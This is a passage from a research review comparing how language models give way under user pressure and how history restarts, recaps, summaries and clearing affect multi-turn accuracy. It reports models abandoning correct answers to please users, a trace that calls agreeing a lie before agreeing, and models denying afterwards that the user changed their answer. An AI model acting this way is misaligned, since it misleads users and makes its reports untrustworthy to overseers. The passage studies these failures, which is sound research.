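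## Reasoning models compared with non-reasoning models under user pressure

In the running-sum task and the other long tasks, a wrong answer was already in the history when the model began to reason. Under user pressure, the model usually starts with the right answer but may abandon it to agree with the user. Reasoning before replying could help the model keep its answer when the user has given no reason to change it, but could also produce reasons to agree. Most of the studies below measure accuracy on questions with known answers. Some measure the model's positions, such as the side it takes in a debate or its advice about a personal decision.

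### Scoring a conversation under pressure

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a benchmark with two measures. Turn of flip is how long a model holds its position before first giving it up, and number of flips is how often its position changes from one turn to the next. Final accuracy, the share of conversations that end on the right answer, is a useful third measure.

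Suppose three models each get the whole snowball problem in one message, and the user then insists four times that the answer is three hours, not five.

| | Answers over five turns | Turns held | Flips | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | five, five, three, three, three | 2 | 1 | No |
| Model B | five, five, three, five, five | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Model C | five, five, three, five, three | 2 | 3 | No |

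Turn of flip doesn't distinguish these models. Model A has the fewest flips, but it is wrong for most of the conversation. Hong and colleagues formally define turn of flip as the first turn on which the model gives way, which can't be lower than 1. One of their published averages is 0.83, so their scores evidently count the turns the model held before giving way, as the table does.

### Comparisons between different models

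SYCON-Bench tested 17 models in five-turn conversations of three kinds. In the debates, the model defends an assigned side while the user repeats the same disagreement four times without giving an argument. In the other two kinds, the user defends a stereotype or a false assumption with anecdotes and growing confidence. The table shows the average number of turns for which chat and reasoning models from two developers held their position.

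| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o3-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4.16 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.97 |
| Stereotypes | 1.99 | 2.72 | 1.23 | 2.31 |
| False assumptions | 2.88 | 3.21 | 2.92 | 2.98 |

The reasoning model held its position longer in all six comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.06 turns. The chat models tended to agree with the user immediately, while the reasoning models gave structured arguments before giving in. Reasoning occasionally made things worse. For example, when a user asked whether anyone even lived in Crimea, one reasoning model gave a long geopolitical explanation and never corrected the assumption behind the question.

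*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared nine reasoning models with GPT-4o. Each time a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it faced eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise, or a specific wrong answer. GPT-4o averaged 91.3% accuracy over the challenges. Seven of the reasoning models averaged 95 to 99%, but DeepSeek-R1 averaged 89.9% and Claude 4.5 averaged 86.3%. Claude 4.5 gave up 52% of its initially correct answers at least once, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Because the reasoning models differed more from one another than most of them did from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o is also older and less accurate, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

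*SPINE* makes a closer comparison between two versions of Olmo-3-7B that differ in their later training. After up to 25 turns with a persistent simulated user, the reasoning version endorsed the user's false premise in 88% of conversations and the ordinary chat version in 90%. On stereotypes, the reasoning version did worse, at 62% against 44% for the chat version. Both versions saw only the ten most recent turns.

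### The same model with reasoning on and off

Testing one model with reasoning on and off avoids the training differences between separate models. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, again using eight challenges per question. Reasoning clearly helped, but the model still often gave in. On general-knowledge questions, it flipped to a wrong answer in 30.1% of cases with reasoning off and 12.0% with it on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, the rates were 37.1% and 17.5%.

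Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, ran the same kind of test on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off and at its maximum. The model answered a question, and the user then pushed a fixed wrong answer or a position three times. The researchers counted how often the model endorsed it by the end, excluding conversations where it had done so from the start. Some questions were logic puzzles in which refuting the user's answer required combining 4 to 16 clues.

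| | Claude Sonnet 5, off | Claude Sonnet 5, maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna, off | GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the hard puzzles before any pressure | 69.9% | 100.0% | 24.4% | 98.1% |
| Adopted the user's wrong puzzle answer | 19.2% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Endorsed the user's personal choice | 44.2% | 25.2% | 91.0% | 89.6% |

Some of Claude's longest replies are missing because they exceeded the token limit. In the puzzle conversations observed in both settings, its rate of adopting the wrong answer fell by 7.8 percentage points.

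The first row of the table probably explains the second. Yang and colleagues tested eight models with reasoning off and found that they gave in on 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve, but on only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Much of what looks like weakness under pressure occurs because the model has no answer of its own and follows a user who sounds certain, and reasoning gives the model an answer.

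The personal choices in this benchmark concern mental health and wellbeing, and have no correct answer to work out. Reasoning made Claude noticeably less likely to endorse them but hardly changed GPT-5.6 Luna. This evidence is the most closely related to character and values, but it covers only two models with different results, so it doesn't support a general claim. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that written reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in final decisions, and that models were more sycophantic on subjective tasks.

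### Repetition, emotion and authority

The wording of the pressure seems to make little difference. With reasoning off, the eight models Yang and colleagues tested adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations when the user only repeated it, 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority, and 13.2% when the user added emotion.

*SPINE* seems to contradict this for emotional appeals, which weakened the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20 to 26% for other tactics. But its simulated user chose each tactic after reading the model's last reply, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already weakening. Yang and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because they fixed the user's messages in advance and tested the tactics on the same questions, although their conversations were much shorter.

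In the nine-model study, naming a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, while claiming expertise was the least effective for most of them. Citing a source may be more effective than claiming expertise, even when the model can't look the source up. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) found in *Correction or Manipulation?* that five of seven models were more likely to concede when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, even though the user never said what the textbook contained.

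### Reasoning traces when a model gives way

In some traces from these conversations, the model starts to doubt a settled answer after the user asks only "Are you sure?". In others, it defers to the user's claimed expertise or to what most people supposedly think. Sometimes the reasoning looks like a justification for agreeing. Feng and colleagues describe calculation errors and one-sided arguments that lead to the user's answer.

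The available counts of these patterns are not very informative. In the nine-model study, self-doubt and social conformity each account for about a quarter of failures, but the category assigned mostly depends on the user's message. A flip after "Are you sure?" counts as self-doubt, and a flip after "Most people disagree with this" counts as conformity. The researchers identified another category, reasoning fatigue, by repeated reversals, so its count equals the number of conversations with repeated reversals for every model.

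Sometimes a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning trace but gives the wrong one in its reply. In one example from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a user asked Qwen3-32B "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model settled on C, the correct option, in its trace, then answered D in its reply. With reasoning on, about half of the first flips on the two multiple-choice sets followed this pattern. With reasoning off, the figure was 13 to 15%, but that is hard to interpret because the model then has no separate trace.

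*SPINE* found the correct position in the reasoning trace in 50 to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and topic. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. Its trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply.

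The paper concludes that the model chooses to please the user, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A correct fact in the trace shows that the model had the fact available, but it doesn't show what caused the reply.

Chance may also explain some of the mismatches in Qwen3-32B. Just before the answer letter, the right letter was the most probable one in 84% of these cases, with an average probability of 0.82. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that something overrides the reasoning as the model writes its answer. But sampling at that probability gives a wrong letter 18% of the time, and the researchers selected these cases because the letter was wrong. Chance probably doesn't explain all the mismatches, since they were concentrated where the user had named a wrong option. Sampling many replies from the same trace would show how much chance contributes.

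Asking a model afterwards whether the user's message changed its answer is not a dependable alternative. Basta and colleagues put this question to models that had abandoned a correct answer when nothing in the conversation except the user's insistence could have prompted the change. Most models usually said yes, but Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of cases. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify the models' explanations, so the exact rates are uncertain.

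Reasoning traces sometimes control what a model does. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-archiving experiment, reasoning swapped in from another history largely determined the agent's actions. When a user pressures a model, its trace is reasonable evidence of whether it could still reach the right answer, but much weaker evidence of why it gave that answer up.

### The user's latest message or the model's own concession

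Self-conditioning on a concession can explain only what a model does after its first concession. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 84% of the endorsements present at the end had begun right after the user's first push. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also points to the user's message. Generic pushback engaged particular attention heads (small components that move information between parts of the text), and several of these heads seemed to suppress the model's original correct answer.

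It is less clear why models maintain a concession, because the user usually keeps insisting while the concession stays in the history. Concessions do not always last. In Yang and colleagues' data, the model endorsed the user's claim on at least one turn in 16.5% of conversations, but on the last turn in only 13.2%, so about one in five conversations with a concession no longer had it at the end.

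Recoveries were common in the nine-model study too. For Claude 4.5, the most frequent pattern was to stay wrong for at least two rounds and then return to the right answer. These recoveries may not show that a model can escape its own concession, because many of the challenges, such as "I don't agree with you. Think again", oppose whatever the model has just said. After a flip, they push it away from the wrong answer. A model that changed its answer whenever someone objected would also recover, and then flip again.

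Early concessions predict later ones in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), where one AI agent tries to persuade another to give up its money. Agents whose first concession was $5 or less eventually gave away everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first concession was between $25 and $50. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would some agents being easier to persuade than others, because those agents would give more both at the start and later.

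To separate the two causes, researchers could replace only the concession with "Acknowledged." and have the model answer the user's last message again. If the model returned to its original answer much more often than in replays that kept the concession, the concession was helping to prevent that return. No study appears to have done this. *SPINE* and the question-answering test of Basta and colleagues stop at the first full concession, so their data can't be used to separate the causes.

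*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) has the nearest design. In one item, a user has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and asks whether this was wrong. The researchers write the assistant's verdict themselves, "wrong" in some runs and "acceptable" in others, and follow it with either an opposing opinion or a neutral message. Holding the verdict fixed isolates the effect of the user's pressure but doesn't show what a concession adds. Weilnhammer and colleagues did replace the model's own bad reply in their mental-health experiment and found a modest lasting effect, but their simulated user could react to the change.

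### Cheap remedies

In the study by Basta and colleagues, a single neutral request to double-check led models to change 0 to 21% of their correct answers and 3 to 40% of their incorrect ones, depending on the model. Whether such a request helps therefore depends on how often the model was wrong initially.

Hong and colleagues had models reason in the third person, as someone called Andrew. In debates, this increased the average number of turns Qwen2.5-7B held its position from 0.83 to 4.02. It didn't help the reasoning models, which were already near the maximum of five. Third-person reasoning combined with an instruction to avoid sycophancy helped the reasoning models with stereotypes, raising DeepSeek-R1's score from 2.72 to 4.59 and o3-mini's from 2.31 to 3.55. Neither third-person reasoning alone nor the combination helped consistently with false assumptions.

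An instruction to put accuracy first can greatly reduce sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who had a personal stake in the answer. The instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, but failures to respond properly to what the user had shared, such as ignoring their distress, rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A longer prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth cut sycophancy failures to 8.2% without increasing those other failures, though the researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules.

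Confidence checks have worked poorly with reasoning models. One method, CARG, writes a confidence score next to each of the model's earlier answers to indicate which ones it should defend. With GPT-5.1, accuracy under challenge was 98.5% without scores, 98.3% with scores taken from the model's answer probabilities, and 98.9% with random numbers. These differences are too small to support Li, Krishnan and Padman's suggestion that random scores help. Confidence also barely predicted whether an answer was right (a correlation of .07), which is the more basic problem.

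Another possible fix, rewriting the reply whenever it disagrees with the trace, harmed 56% of the replies it changed and corrected 13% on the general-knowledge questions in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. The traces often covered both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the rewritten reply could give either one.

### Refusing valid corrections

The user in SYCON-Bench is always wrong, so the benchmark can't detect a refusal to accept valid corrections. Basta and colleagues therefore applied the same pressure to answers the model had got right and answers it had got wrong. If $H$ is the share of right corrections the model accepts, $F$ the share of wrong ones it accepts, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, its ability to tell them apart is

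$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A model that accepts 90% of both right and wrong corrections scores zero, and so does one that accepts 10% of both. Accepting 70% of right corrections and 15% of wrong ones gives a score of about 1.56. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, a variant that reasons more, both scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the three Ministral models scored below 0.9.

The researchers then told models to change an answer only for a reason that survived re-examination. When the user claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 11% of wrong corrections instead of 97%, but it also accepted fewer right ones (38%, down from 99%). GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept either kind and no better at telling them apart. The test is harsh because the user never gave a reason, and the model had given the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so checking again would often have produced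 the same mistake.

Current models seem to revise their answers when users supply evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which new facts justified a revision, and all eight models updated their answers, even with the instruction to put accuracy first.

The tests that switch reasoning on and off score only cases in which the user is wrong, so they can't show whether reasoning makes a model better at judging corrections or just less likely to accept them. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) offers a hint from models with their reasoning mode off, by varying how much they could write before giving a final answer. The user's only challenge was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

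| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, up to 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

More room to write mostly helped the models fix mistakes and did not make them reliably firmer. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the correction rate and $k$ the rate of abandoning right answers, the change in accuracy is

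$$(1-a)c - ak$$

which is positive only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%, so being challenged improved its accuracy. At 85% accuracy, the same two rates would make the challenge harmful.

Lee also tried to reduce capitulation by adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activations, in a test where the model answered without reasoning. The adjustment cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero and the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same.

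## Simulated conversations with restarts, recaps and reminders

An application can also change the conversation history before the model reads it. Most tests of this measure task accuracy on the SHARDED conversations of Laban and colleagues or close variants. Only the studies of system-prompt reminders measure anything close to a persona.

In the snowball problem, the user sends five messages: the question, a remark that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and the fact that some melt. Suppose the model answers "three hours" after the fourth message, before the user mentions the melting. The remedies differ in what the model reads before its last reply.

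| Remedy | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None | The five messages, with its own four replies between them |
| Restart with one request | One message with the question and all the facts |
| Recap at the end | The whole conversation, then a sixth message that repeats the other five |
| Recap at every turn | Five growing messages, each repeating the earlier ones, with its own replies between them |
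| Rewrite | One request, which a model has composed from the conversation |

Only the restart and the rewrite remove "three hours", but a rewrite can bring it back if the model writing the new text treats the old answer as a fact.

### Restarts and recaps

CONCAT, the control that puts all the user's fragments into one message, amounts to a restart with a perfect rewrite. Laban and colleagues already had the list of facts, so no model had to extract it from a conversation. They compared CONCAT with two kinds of recap, RECAP (at the end) and SNOWBALL (at every turn), on code, database queries, tool calls and mathematics.

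| Average score | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The researchers put SNOWBALL's benefit at 15 to 20%, but only the GPT-4o result falls in that range.

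RECAP ends with the CONCAT message, yet its scores are 18 and 14 points lower than when the model reads that message alone. The earlier conversation must cause the difference. It contains both the user's scattered messages and the model's replies, so the test doesn't isolate the replies. But the replies are the likelier cause, because the user's messages agree with the recap. RECAP scores lower even though the recap gives the model one more attempt and a right answer at any point counts.

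That extra attempt may be why RECAP did better than SNOWBALL, which also ends with a full restatement. SNOWBALL also makes the conversation longer, so that by the fifth message the user has made 15 statements instead of five. But an application could use SNOWBALL, whereas RECAP requires knowing which message will be the user's last.

Removing the replies without restating the request often isn't enough either. Neutralization by Li and colleagues recovered only about a seventh of the gap, while CONCAT recovered over 90% in the table above. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, and simple deletion did much better in some of the mathematics tests. Still, it suggests that gathering the user's requirements in one place provides a benefit beyond that of removing the replies.

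Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong. To avoid retyping, users can ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new chat. The weakness is that the model still has its old replies in context when it writes the consolidation.

Making the model less random is no substitute for these remedies. At temperature 0, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs shrank from 17.8 to 2.8 points on FULL tasks. On SHARDED tasks, the gap was still about 30 points even with the simulated user also at temperature 0, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

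### ERGO: restarting when uncertainty jumps

An automatic restart needs a trigger. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use the model's uncertainty about its next token. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ of a reply with $n$ tokens, the average entropy of the reply at turn $t$ is

$$\bar{H}^{(t)} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_v P_i(v)\log P_i(v)$$

ERGO restarts the conversation when the model's average token entropy rises by more than a threshold $\tau$ from one turn to the next, or $\bar{H}^{(t)} - \bar{H}^{(t-1)} > \tau$. With natural logarithms, a token the model is certain of has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The threshold for GPT-4.1 is 0.2, so a rise from 0.15 to 0.40 would trigger a restart.

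The model then rewrites all the user's messages up to that point into one prompt, without seeing its own replies. A fresh instance answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Khalid and colleagues set each model's threshold using about 80 examples from school mathematics. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such problems in one message, so they set its threshold at the 90th percentile of its entropy changes, and only the largest 10% trigger a restart. They kept each model's threshold the same for every task.

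The table averages the published scores for five tasks. The last column gives the average number of user messages for each restart.

| | CONCAT | SHARDED | ERGO | Messages per restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 51 |

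The average gain is 23 points, a relative gain of 56.6%, but restarts probably did not produce all of it. A conversation has about six user messages, so GPT-4o restarted in at most one conversation in eight. Even if every restart had turned a failure into a success, its score would have risen by about 12 points, but the table shows a rise of 23. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 could have gained at most 16 points, but its reported gain is 21. The averages may hide tasks with far more frequent restarts. If not, the most likely explanation is that Khalid and colleagues took the CONCAT and SHARDED scores from Laban's study and ran only ERGO themselves, on samples of 50 or 100 questions per task. Llama's code score also looks odd, because it is 52.0 with ERGO but 21.2 when the model got everything in one message.

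A smaller experiment compares three restart rules within the same study. It used 50 questions per task and restarted Llama 3.1 8B's conversations when entropy jumped, at random, or after every five messages. On tool calls, the entropy rule gained 12.5 points, compared with 4.5 for random restarts and 8.5 for fixed ones, and it used fewer restarts than either. On database queries, the entropy rule gained 40.0 points, compared with 26.1 for fixed restarts, but it used more than twice as many restarts. These results suggest that the timing of restarts probably matters, though the samples are small.

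Each restart requires two extra model calls, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it. The added computation is negligible for GPT-4o, while Llama restarted about once per conversation. Restarting after every rise in entropy, however small, did no better than restarting at Llama's calibrated threshold. The method also needs token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface supplied only the top 20 for each position, which makes the entropy estimate less precise.

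ERGO uses entropy, a measure of the model's hesitation, to decide when to restart, so it can miss confident errors. If a model wrongly says "three hours" with complete confidence and stays confident, ERGO will not restart the conversation. The rewriting can also fail. On table captions, Llama's score fell from 13.3 to 12.3 because the model struggled to reproduce whole tables in the new prompt.

### MT-OSC: condensing as the conversation proceeds

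An application can also shorten the history on a schedule. In *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model condenses the first four exchanges into one short user message and one short reply, working in the background while the chat model answers the fifth message from the full history. From the sixth message onward, the chat model reads the condensed pair and the newest exchanges. The process repeats after every three further exchanges, so a ten-message conversation needs two condensing calls before its last reply. The snowball conversation would end before the chat model used the condensed version.

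The main test used Llama 3.3 70B for both the conversation and the condensing.

| | Full history | MT-OSC |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 81.1% | 86.8% |
| School mathematics | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| Python code | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Following a first instruction over ten documents | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| Questions about one document (rating out of 10) | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Across all ten datasets, the difference in performance was not statistically significant. In conversations with at least six user messages, average accuracy for 13 chat models rose from 80% to 83%, and 12 of the 13 improved. GPT-4o gained the most, from 72% to 82%. These figures may understate the benefit, because most tests credit a right answer at any turn, and condensing can't help a conversation the model has already solved.

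All 13 models did worse when the user pasted in a document and then asked ten questions about it. In this task, the condensed version has to keep details that nobody has asked about yet. As a safeguard, Singh and colleagues skip condensing when the model's replies overlap heavily and the user has written over 1,000 tokens. This evidently didn't prevent the drop on the document questions, but removing the safeguard halved the score on table captions, from 0.18 to 0.09.

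Dropping everything older than four exchanges did worse than keeping the full history. It lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on tool calls from 61.5% to 51.9%, while MT-OSC raised it to 69.2%. Adding distracting messages to the conversations increased MT-OSC's advantage from about 4 points to as much as 7.

One of their examples shows how a summary can attribute a model's assumption to the user. A user says that Elvis leaves his house and drives west for five hours, without giving a speed. The model assumes 60 miles per hour and calculates 300 miles. An ordinary summarizing prompt puts both numbers in the summary of what the user said. Later replies would then rely on a summary that doesn't identify the speed as a guess.

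MT-OSC's condensing prompt includes worked examples of what to keep, and it produced a user message without the invented speed. But the condensed reply still included the claim that Elvis had driven 300 miles. The method moved the assumption from the user's message back to the model's reply without removing it or marking it as a guess.

### A mediator that rewrites the request

Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole transcript and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant answers only that request.

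The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derived from examples. Each example pairs a failed SHARDED conversation with the one-message version of the same task, on which the model succeeded. Five examples per task were enough. Giving the mediator the raw examples worked about as well as giving it the rules but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

The table averages code, database queries, tool calls and mathematics, with five runs of each task.

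| | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Tool calls improved most, by 40 to 46 points. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary averaged only 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, averaged 56.5. The summary lowered the database score from 52.5 to 44.9. Stating the task the user now wants done seems to help much more than recording what happened in the conversation.

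Liu and colleagues' explanation is that models misread what users mean. The experiment can't separate this from self-conditioning, because the mediator also removes the assistant's old replies, as a remedy for self-conditioning would. One of the mediator's rules is to collect details "provided exclusively by the user" and to ignore the AI's responses.

The rules might also work less well with real users, because they come from the same kind of simulated conversation as the test, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated users all behave in similar ways. The mediator adds a model call whenever it rewrites a request, and if the rewrite is bad, the assistant doesn't have the original text to check it against.

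### Checking what a reply depends on

The remedies so far replace large parts of the history. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a map of which claims in a conversation depend on which others. A language model labels what each message does, such as stating an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim, and an ordinary program then updates the map.

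If $\text{Dep}^*(\alpha)$ is the set of claims that a reply $\alpha$ rests on, directly or indirectly and including itself, and $S$ is the set of claims that still stand, the reply passes the check when

$$\text{Dep}^*(\alpha) \subseteq S$$

In the snowball conversation, "three hours" depends on the rate, the target and the assumption that no snowballs melt. When the user mentions the melting, that assumption turns out to be false, and the program can flag "three hours" while leaving the rate and the target in place. This is much more selective than a restart, but it works only if the language model recorded the assumption, which nobody had stated.

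The program finds the claims affected by a change exactly, in less than a millionth of a second. The labelling is less reliable. In a 13-message debugging conversation written for the study, the best model labelled 63% of the messages exactly right, and no model exceeded 50% on the four messages where a claim's status changed. The labelling was nearly perfect on a benchmark with explicit edits to a list of facts.

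The main experiments use the map to choose which facts a model reads before answering a question, not to have it withdraw and rewrite a flagged reply. In one test, a model must judge a conclusion again after each of seven changes to the facts. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16.1% of cases when it read everything, 24.2% when a search tool picked the relevant text, and 34.8% with the map.

In long open-ended conversations, the map helped when the conversation had revised something relevant to the question. Answers to those questions scored 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with search. Where nothing had changed, the scores were 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with search. Labelling a text of about 6,000 tokens used 96,600 tokens, roughly as many as rereading the whole text for each of 16 questions.

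### Requests that depend on an earlier reply

SHARDED conversations favour restarts, as they favour deletion, because the user's messages contain everything the task needs. Huang and colleagues criticize Laban's study and ERGO for relying on this design, which omits changes of topic and self-contained requests.

Suppose the user follows the snowball problem with "why did you subtract eight?" That number appears only in the model's reply. After an ERGO restart, the model would still have its newest answer but nothing it had said before the restart. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that this could discard essential context in open-ended conversations. MT-OSC and the mediator both read the model's replies, so they can carry forward such details, but also wrong assumptions.

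### Reminders of an assigned role

Developers usually assign a model's role in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Models including Llama 2 70B followed their prompts significantly less well within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this decline to the system prompt receiving a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

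An application can counteract this by repeating the system prompt during the conversation. The 2024 study also proposed split-softmax, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt, and found that it compared favourably with repetition. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, so most applications can't use it. The models tested in that study are also now old.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured drift as the difference between a model's token probabilities and those of a reference model that stays on its goal. In simulated conversations, this difference levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. This is encouraging evidence for using reminders, although staying on a goal is only part of keeping a character.

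A reminder leaves the old replies in the context, as RECAP does, so it probably has a similar limit. Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated patients drifted despite a reminder at every step. Constant reminders worked in Serval's counting task, but they gave the model the exact number it needed. A system prompt can rarely be as specific about how a character should respond to a particular message.

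## Agent benchmarks with windowed, cleared and summarized histories

A chat model that loses its old answer to the snowball problem can work it out again from the user's messages. An agent's history also holds the results of its actions, such as the contents of a file or the price of a product, which the agent can't recover by reasoning. If these results disappear from the context, the agent has to fetch them again or guess.

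Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested a GPT-5.6 Luna agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands for a user in simulated apps. The agent solved 84.1% of tasks with its whole history, but only 53.2% when old turns were dropped to save space. Success fell only slightly on easy tasks, but from 69.8% to 18.5% on hard ones.

Most of the experiments below measure task success. A few measure whether an agent keeps to its rules or assigned goal, which is closer to character and values than task success is.

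### Conversational inertia

Keeping the whole history has a drawback if the agent copies itself. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for copying in the attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it attended disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, earlier replies took a growing share of the attention, while the share for the environment's messages stayed about the same. The researchers call this conversational inertia.

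The attention pattern alone is weak evidence of harm. An agent's replies usually follow a fixed format, so tokens in matching positions often do the same job, and Wan and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the pattern causes failures. Their maze experiment is more convincing. They planted four moves in an agent's history, either useful ones or a pointless "right, left, right, left", and let it continue from the same square for up to 60 steps. After the pointless moves, an agent that could see only its last six rounds scored 3.1, while one whose history was periodically cleared scored 32.8. The planted moves had left the first agent's context by then, so it was presumably copying its own earlier repetitions of them.

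### Window, clearing and summary compared

Wan and colleagues compared four ways of handling the history. A round is one observation from the environment and the model's reply to it.

| Strategy | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Full history | All rounds, in most games up to a cap of 20 to 60 |
| Window | The latest 6 rounds |
| Clearing | A history that grows until it would reach 12 rounds, then shrinks to the latest one |
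| Summary | The same as clearing, plus a summary written at each clearing |

If $n_t$ is the number of rounds in the context at step $t$, $H$ the limit and $L$ the number of rounds that survive a clearing, then

$$n_t = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } n_{t-1}+1 = H \\ n_{t-1}+1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $L=1$ and $H=12$, the history length cycles from 1 to 11 and averages 6, the same as the window, but clearing regularly leaves the agent with almost nothing to copy. Clearing also suits prompt caching better, because the beginning of the context stays the same between clearings.

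The table shows average scores over eight environments: a maze, ALFWorld, WebShop, a crafting game, Frozen Lake, Hangman, 2048 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. The models answered without a separate reasoning mode.

| | Full history | Window | Summary | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

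All three models scored lowest with full history. Wan and colleagues report that clearing the history beat windowing it by about 4% across the models, but the gap was only 0.6 points for Llama.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the maze, clearing raised Qwen3-8B from 39.0 to 83.0. Every maze observation includes the agent's position, the goal and the nearby walls, so the agent loses little when its history is cleared. GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in ALFWorld (62.0, against 54.5 with clearing) and WebShop (45.5 against 39.8), where it helps to remember what one has already looked at. The value of remembering can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B did better with clearing in the same two environments. Qwen3-8B may benefit from clearing there because it copies itself more than GPT-4o-mini does.

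The running-sum task is the extreme case of a task that needs little memory, because each step requires only the latest total, the dictionary and the new word. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the smaller this window was, the longer the model went without a mistake. But they say that a fixed window suits only tasks without long-range dependencies.

### Training on short-context preferences

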